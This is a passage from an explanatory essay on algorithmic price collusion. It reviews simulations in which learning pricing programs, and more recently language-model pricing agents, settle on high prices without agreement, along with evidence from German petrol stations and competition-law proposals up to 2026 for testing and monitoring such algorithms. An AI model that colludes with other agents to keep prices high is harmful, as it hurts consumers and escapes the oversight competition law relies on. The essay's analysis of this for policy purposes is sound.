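Den Boer and colleagues object to calling any of this autonomous. They argue that a program follows its code, and that anyone who had studied the equations could have known in advance that collusive equilibria were possible. That is true, but competitive outcomes were possible too. In the two-price model, always charging the low price was an equilibrium throughout, and only 3.6% of runs ended there. Which equilibrium two programs reach, if they reach one at all, depends on how they happen to affect each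 other as they learn. In that sense, Klein's experiment is a clear example of joint behaviour that nobody wrote into either program.

Each program also seems to learn how to respond to one particular partner, rather than how to collude in general. Calvano and colleagues took programs that had learned to collude and matched them with new partners from other sessions. The profit gain fell from 85% to about 20%. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso did the same with learning switched off, the average price fell from 67% of the way between the competitive and monopoly prices to 13%. Even programs from pairs that had settled on the same price could not coordinate with each other.

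This limits what we can infer from Klein's result about larger groups of AI systems. In his market, two programs compete only with each other, hundreds of thousands of times, while nothing else changes. A program that regularly faced new competitors would have far less opportunity to settle into such a pattern. But when programs in Calvano's experiment were given new partners and kept learning, the new pairs returned to high prices in less than a tenth of the time the original pairs had needed, although their profits ended up somewhat lower.

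## What Klein proposes for competition policy

Klein wants competition authorities to find out how firms use pricing algorithms before regulating them, and to keep any rules narrow. He set out his views in his July 2020 essay for practitioners and at the end of the November 2020 revision of his paper. In the essay, he responds to three common reasons for dismissing the subject: that there are no cases, that existing law could deal with any that arose, and that algorithms colluding by themselves are science fiction.

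### Three reasons for doing nothing

In *The Fundamental Unimportance of Algorithmic Collusion for Antitrust Law* (2020), Thibault Schrepel, a legal scholar then at Utrecht University, reported that a search of a legal database for "algorithmic collusion" found no cases, although Google Scholar listed 141 academic articles on it since 2017. He attributed the topic's popularity to publication bias and urged authorities to spend their resources where they could already measure harm to consumers.

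Klein thinks it is perhaps even suspicious that so few cases have come to light, given the large potential profits, because firms may have become better at avoiding detection. This argument is weak, since there would also be few cases if collusion were rare. His better evidence is that software companies openly advertise their products as a way to avoid price wars. One such product was RepricerExpress, a pricing program for Amazon sellers. A seller that decides on its own to use software this way breaks no law, so even widespread use would produce no cases.

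Maureen Ohlhausen of the US Federal Trade Commission suggested replacing the word "algorithm" with "a guy named Bob". If the law forbids Bob to do something, it forbids the algorithm too. The Topkins poster case shows how well this test can work. In April 2015 the US Justice Department charged a former e-commerce executive with price fixing, in its antitrust division's first prosecution over an online marketplace. In the related British case, two sellers had agreed not to undercut each other and used software to match their prices. Their emails proved the agreement, which would have been just as illegal if Bob had changed the prices by hand.

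Klein accepts this but thinks Bob would have found the cartel very difficult to sustain without the software. Easily available software could therefore tempt more managers into price fixing, and they may need fewer incriminating emails to organise it. Ohlhausen's test also protects firms that have made no agreement. Bob may legally watch a competitor's prices and conclude that undercutting them is unprofitable, so an algorithm may do the same.

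Klein answered the charge of science fiction with his own simulation and the one by Calvano and colleagues. But he conceded that immediate concern about truly autonomous collusion would be "overblown", because the programs need a long and costly learning period in a stable market. Pricing algorithms can also make it cheaper to change prices and easier to manage stock, and Klein thought it would be a mistake to regulate them across all sectors or to treat their use as unlawful without proof of harm.

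Schrepel also argued that algorithmic collusion is "old wine in new bottles". He saw two problems, detecting it and deciding who is liable, and thought that solutions to both were emerging. Authorities could use algorithms to detect collusion, and he trusted lawyers to assign liability. He was more worried about cartels run on a blockchain, a shared database that no single participant can alter, because software there could punish cheating members automatically and no authority could stop it. His answer on liability assumes that there is an offence, but there may be none if two programs learn to keep prices high without any agreement.

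### Four routes to collusion

Oxera's *The risks of using algorithms in business*, an unsigned article from late 2020, distinguishes four ways in which algorithms could lead to collusion. Klein was working at Oxera by then, and the article cites his simulation. Oxera advises companies as well as regulators, and wrote the article for businesses that might face more scrutiny.

| Route | What happens | How easy it is to achieve | How easy it is to prosecute |
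|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit | Managers agree on prices and use software to carry out the agreement | Increasingly easy with off-the-shelf software | Existing law applies, as in the poster case |
| Hub-and-spoke | Competitors use a common supplier, which coordinates their prices | Plausible where one supplier serves many competitors | Illegal, but authorities must show that the competitors knew the likely effect |
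| Tacit | Each firm independently uses software that discourages price cuts | Difficult when costs, demand or competitors change | Nearly impossible |
| Autonomous | Programs learn to collude by themselves | Shown only in simulations | Very difficult |

The routes that are hardest to prosecute are also the hardest to achieve, and Oxera suggests that authorities can take some comfort from this. But it warns that better technology could make them easier. That has begun to happen with pricing agents built on large language models. There was also evidence from a real market that the harder routes might already be feasible.

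### Evidence from German petrol stations

In his July essay Klein complained that hardly anyone had studied pricing algorithms with real market data. By November he could cite *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, a study of German petrol stations later published as Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024). Germany collects detailed data on petrol prices, and self-learning pricing software became widely available to its stations in 2017.

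The researchers could not see which stations had bought the software, so they looked for sudden changes in behaviour, such as more frequent price changes and faster reactions to competitors. Many stations went from five price changes a day to ten. In the 2020 version of the study, a station counted as an adopter if at least two measures of its behaviour changed within eight weeks. Most of the changes came in mid-2017, which fits the software's arrival.

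A station with a good manager might be more likely to buy the software and would earn more even without it, so comparing adopters with other stations could be misleading. The researchers therefore used the share of a brand's stations that had adopted the software as a sign of whether the brand's headquarters supported it. That support makes a station more likely to adopt but should be unrelated to the quality of its manager.

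The estimates grew as the researchers revised the study. The table compares the 2020 version, as Assad, Calvano and colleagues (2021) describe it in a survey, with the version accepted for publication, which Clark and Ershov (2023) summarise.

| | 2020 version | Accepted version |
|---|---|---|
| Share of stations identified as adopters | About 30% | About 20% |
| Average increase in an adopter's margin | 9% | About 15% |
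| Increase where all competing stations adopted | 28%, in markets with two stations | Almost 40%, in markets with two or three stations |

The last two figures are not directly comparable because the later one includes markets with three stations. The accepted version also used a stricter test for adoption, with four measures of behaviour and a four-week window.

In the 2020 version, margins did not change in two-station markets where only one station adopted the software, or at stations with no competitor in their postcode area. If the software had raised margins just by predicting demand better, margins should have risen at stations without competitors too. The pattern is therefore good evidence that the software weakened competition.

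It is less clear how the algorithms raised margins. Margins began to rise only about a year after both stations had adopted algorithms, which the researchers took as a sign that the algorithms were learning to collude. Clark and Ershov add that where all stations had adopted algorithms, each became more likely to respond to a competitor's price cut by immediately cutting its own price, but no more likely to follow a price increase.

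Klein wrote that the study supported the concern about self-learning algorithms in particular, but the data do not establish this. The researchers observed prices, not the programs that set them. Software companies do not disclose exactly how their products work, and competing stations may have bought the same product. A fixed rule that immediately matched every price cut would also make undercutting pointless, without any learning by the software. The year's delay could then be the time station managers took to notice that price cuts no longer won customers.

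### Market investigations and limits on what algorithms know

Klein's first proposal, that authorities investigate how firms in a market use pricing algorithms, would help to fill this gap. Several authorities already have the power to do this. Clark and Ershov suggest a census of the pricing software that petrol stations use. If the stations with higher margins shared a supplier, authorities could look into how that supplier handles its customers' data and prices. If those stations used different programs, the case would be closer to Klein's simulation.

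His second proposal is to restrict the information that algorithms receive, or to change the market around them. Klein notes that collusion would be impossible in his model if both firms had to change their prices at the same time and their programs could not take past prices into account. Suppose the two bookshops from the earlier example both post new prices at midnight, and their software keeps no record of past prices. If one shop cuts its price from £15 to £14, the other shop's program cannot respond to the cut at the next midnight. Without the threat of such a response, nothing stops the shops from undercutting each other, so the high price cannot last.

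Both conditions are necessary, since Calvano's programs set their prices simultaneously and still colluded by remembering past prices. In practice, a regulator would have to stop firms from using information that anyone can copy from a competitor's website. Simultaneous pricing would also be less efficient, because a shop whose supplier raised its prices at noon would have to wait until midnight to react. Klein asks whether the loss of efficiency would be excessive.

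Forbidding programs to use competitors' prices at all would be simpler, and it would also prevent retaliation in Klein's model. But it could raise prices if the programs are one-period optimisers. Suppose both bookshops use such programs, and by chance both charge £15 on Monday and £14 on Tuesday. Each shop sells five books a day, earning £25 on Monday and £20 on Tuesday. A program without data on the other shop's price will estimate that a price cut wins no customers, and will choose £15. If only one shop had cut its price to £14, it would have earned £40. With data on the other shop's prices, the program could have detected that its cut won no customers because the other shop made the same cut.

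Klein also mentions changes in market design. Justin Johnson, Andrew Rhodes and Matthijs Wildenbeest studied one such change, in which an online marketplace shows customers more of a seller's products when the seller cuts its price. Assad, Calvano and colleagues report that this can curb algorithmic collusion and that some policies of this kind also raise the marketplace's profits. A marketplace might therefore adopt them voluntarily, but petrol stations have no equivalent intermediary, since each driver chooses where to stop.

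### Testing what an algorithm does

Klein's third proposal, following Harrington, is that authorities examine how an algorithm responds to competitors instead of relying on evidence of communication. Authorities can run a program and observe how it behaves, whereas they cannot observe a manager's private strategy. As an example, Klein offers his own test, in which he forced one program to cut its price.

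Testing could also make a remedy possible. Courts have hesitated to order firms to ignore how their competitors will react, but they could order a firm to stop using a particular program. In *Algorithmic Collusion: A Real Problem for Competition Policy?* (2020), Calvano and colleagues propose that authorities demand a suspect algorithm, test it in a simulated copy of its market, and ask the firm to stop using it if it tends strongly to collude. They point out that people, by contrast, cannot forget how to collude once they have learned.

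The difficulty is that competition can look like punishment. Suppose one bookshop cuts its price from £15 to £14 and the other responds with £13. This looks like retaliation, but £13 is also the second shop's most profitable price that day. It would sell ten books and earn £30, compared with £20 if it matched the £14. A program designed to maximise only that day's profit would also charge £13.

An authority would have to check whether prices soon returned to £15 and whether the first shop lost money overall. If both happened, collusion would be a more likely explanation. This would not be conclusive, because strategies that are not an equilibrium can produce the same pattern, as in den Boer and colleagues' example. Den Boer and colleagues recommend testing permanent price changes as well as brief cuts. Klein's best-reply check would be more reliable still, but an authority would have to estimate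 how many customers each price would attract, which Klein knew exactly.

A more recent proposal has the same problem. Sivachandran and Paleja (2026), in *Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games*, compare the prices a program chooses after its competitor has kept to the collusive price with those it chooses after the competitor has departed from it. They prove, under certain assumptions, that the two sets of prices must differ by some minimum amount if punishment is sustaining collusion. Finding no difference would therefore rule out collusion sustained by punishment. But a difference alone would not prove collusion, because the bookshop that responds to £14 with £13 purely for that day's profit would also show one.

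An authority would also need to test the competing programs together. Calvano's programs colluded far less when the researchers matched them with new partners, so a program tested against a stand-in might appear competitive. Klein acknowledges that turning the general idea into practical policy will be the big challenge.

Den Boer and colleagues would have authorities focus more narrowly. In the 2026 version of their study, they see no reason yet for authorities to be overly suspicious of pricing algorithms, unless firms use them to carry out a cartel agreement or someone has written them to collude. They had earlier advised authorities to learn to recognise colluding software from its code, which would probably contain one part for colluding, another for competing, and a mechanism for choosing between them. Checking the code would spare firms whose programs merely react to competitors, but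 it could miss strategies like those in Klein's simulation, which appeared in the programs' learned tables and not in their code. Missing them would matter little if such programs learn too slowly to be useful, as den Boer and colleagues argue, but the results with language models make that argument harder to rely on.

Calvano and colleagues give three reasons why the law tolerates tacit collusion: people rarely manage it, authorities would struggle to detect it, and there is no obvious remedy. They argue that all three may be weaker for algorithms. They support the first point with an analogy to chess and Go, where learning programs now play far better than people, and suggest that programs might likewise become better at colluding. The analogy is shaky, because a program wins at chess by exploiting its opponent's mistakes, whereas collusion requires it to pass up an immediate gain. In some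 simulations, more sophisticated learning has lowered prices. Despite their concern, Calvano and colleagues found it difficult to say in 2020 whether the law should change.

### The law in 2026

Authorities have since become much more active, mainly against competitors that share software or information. A March 2026 briefing from the law firm Paul, Weiss says the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) opened its first substantial case of this kind on 2 March, into alleged information sharing through algorithms in the hotel sector. European Commission officials have confirmed several confidential investigations into algorithmic pricing. In the United States, the Justice Department sued RealPage in August 2024, alleging that its software had helped landlords coordinate rents. Private plaintiffs had already brought more than 20 lawsuits against the company.

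Sivachandran and Paleja present RealPage as an example of collusion that algorithms learned, while Clark and Ershov compare the private lawsuits over RealPage to claims of hub-and-spoke collusion. In a hub-and-spoke case, a common supplier gives a court a link between the competitors. Klein's programs had no such link. Paul, Weiss advises companies that an algorithm used by competitors carries less legal risk if it relies only on public data. But Klein's programs needed only the competitor's current price, which any customer could see.

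Both the CMA and the Commission hold companies fully responsible for what their algorithms do, so a company cannot escape liability for price fixing by blaming its software. In a March 2026 paper on AI agents, which can act for a business or a customer with some independence, the CMA added that UK consumer law applies whether people or AI make the decisions. But companies are responsible only for conduct that the law already forbids, and that generally still excludes collusion that algorithms learn independently.

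The UK has gone furthest towards the powers that Klein's proposals require. Collusion there is still illegal only if businesses have a common understanding. But according to Paul, Weiss, the CMA could open a market investigation without evidence of such an understanding if predictable algorithms were keeping prices high, and a 2024 law allows it to test algorithms directly. The European Commission is preparing a study of modern pricing methods and the risk of collusion. Germany has banned a large online platform from using algorithms to influence its sellers' prices, but it treated the practice as an abuse of a dominant position, which does not require an agreement between competitors.

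In response to the gap that Harrington described, Sethi (2026) argues in *The Algorithmic Antitrust Paradox* that existing US antitrust law can reach tacit collusion by algorithms. He notes that scholars have largely assumed it cannot, because such collusion involves no agreement. In his view, the reasons for tolerating tacit collusion between people do not apply to algorithms.
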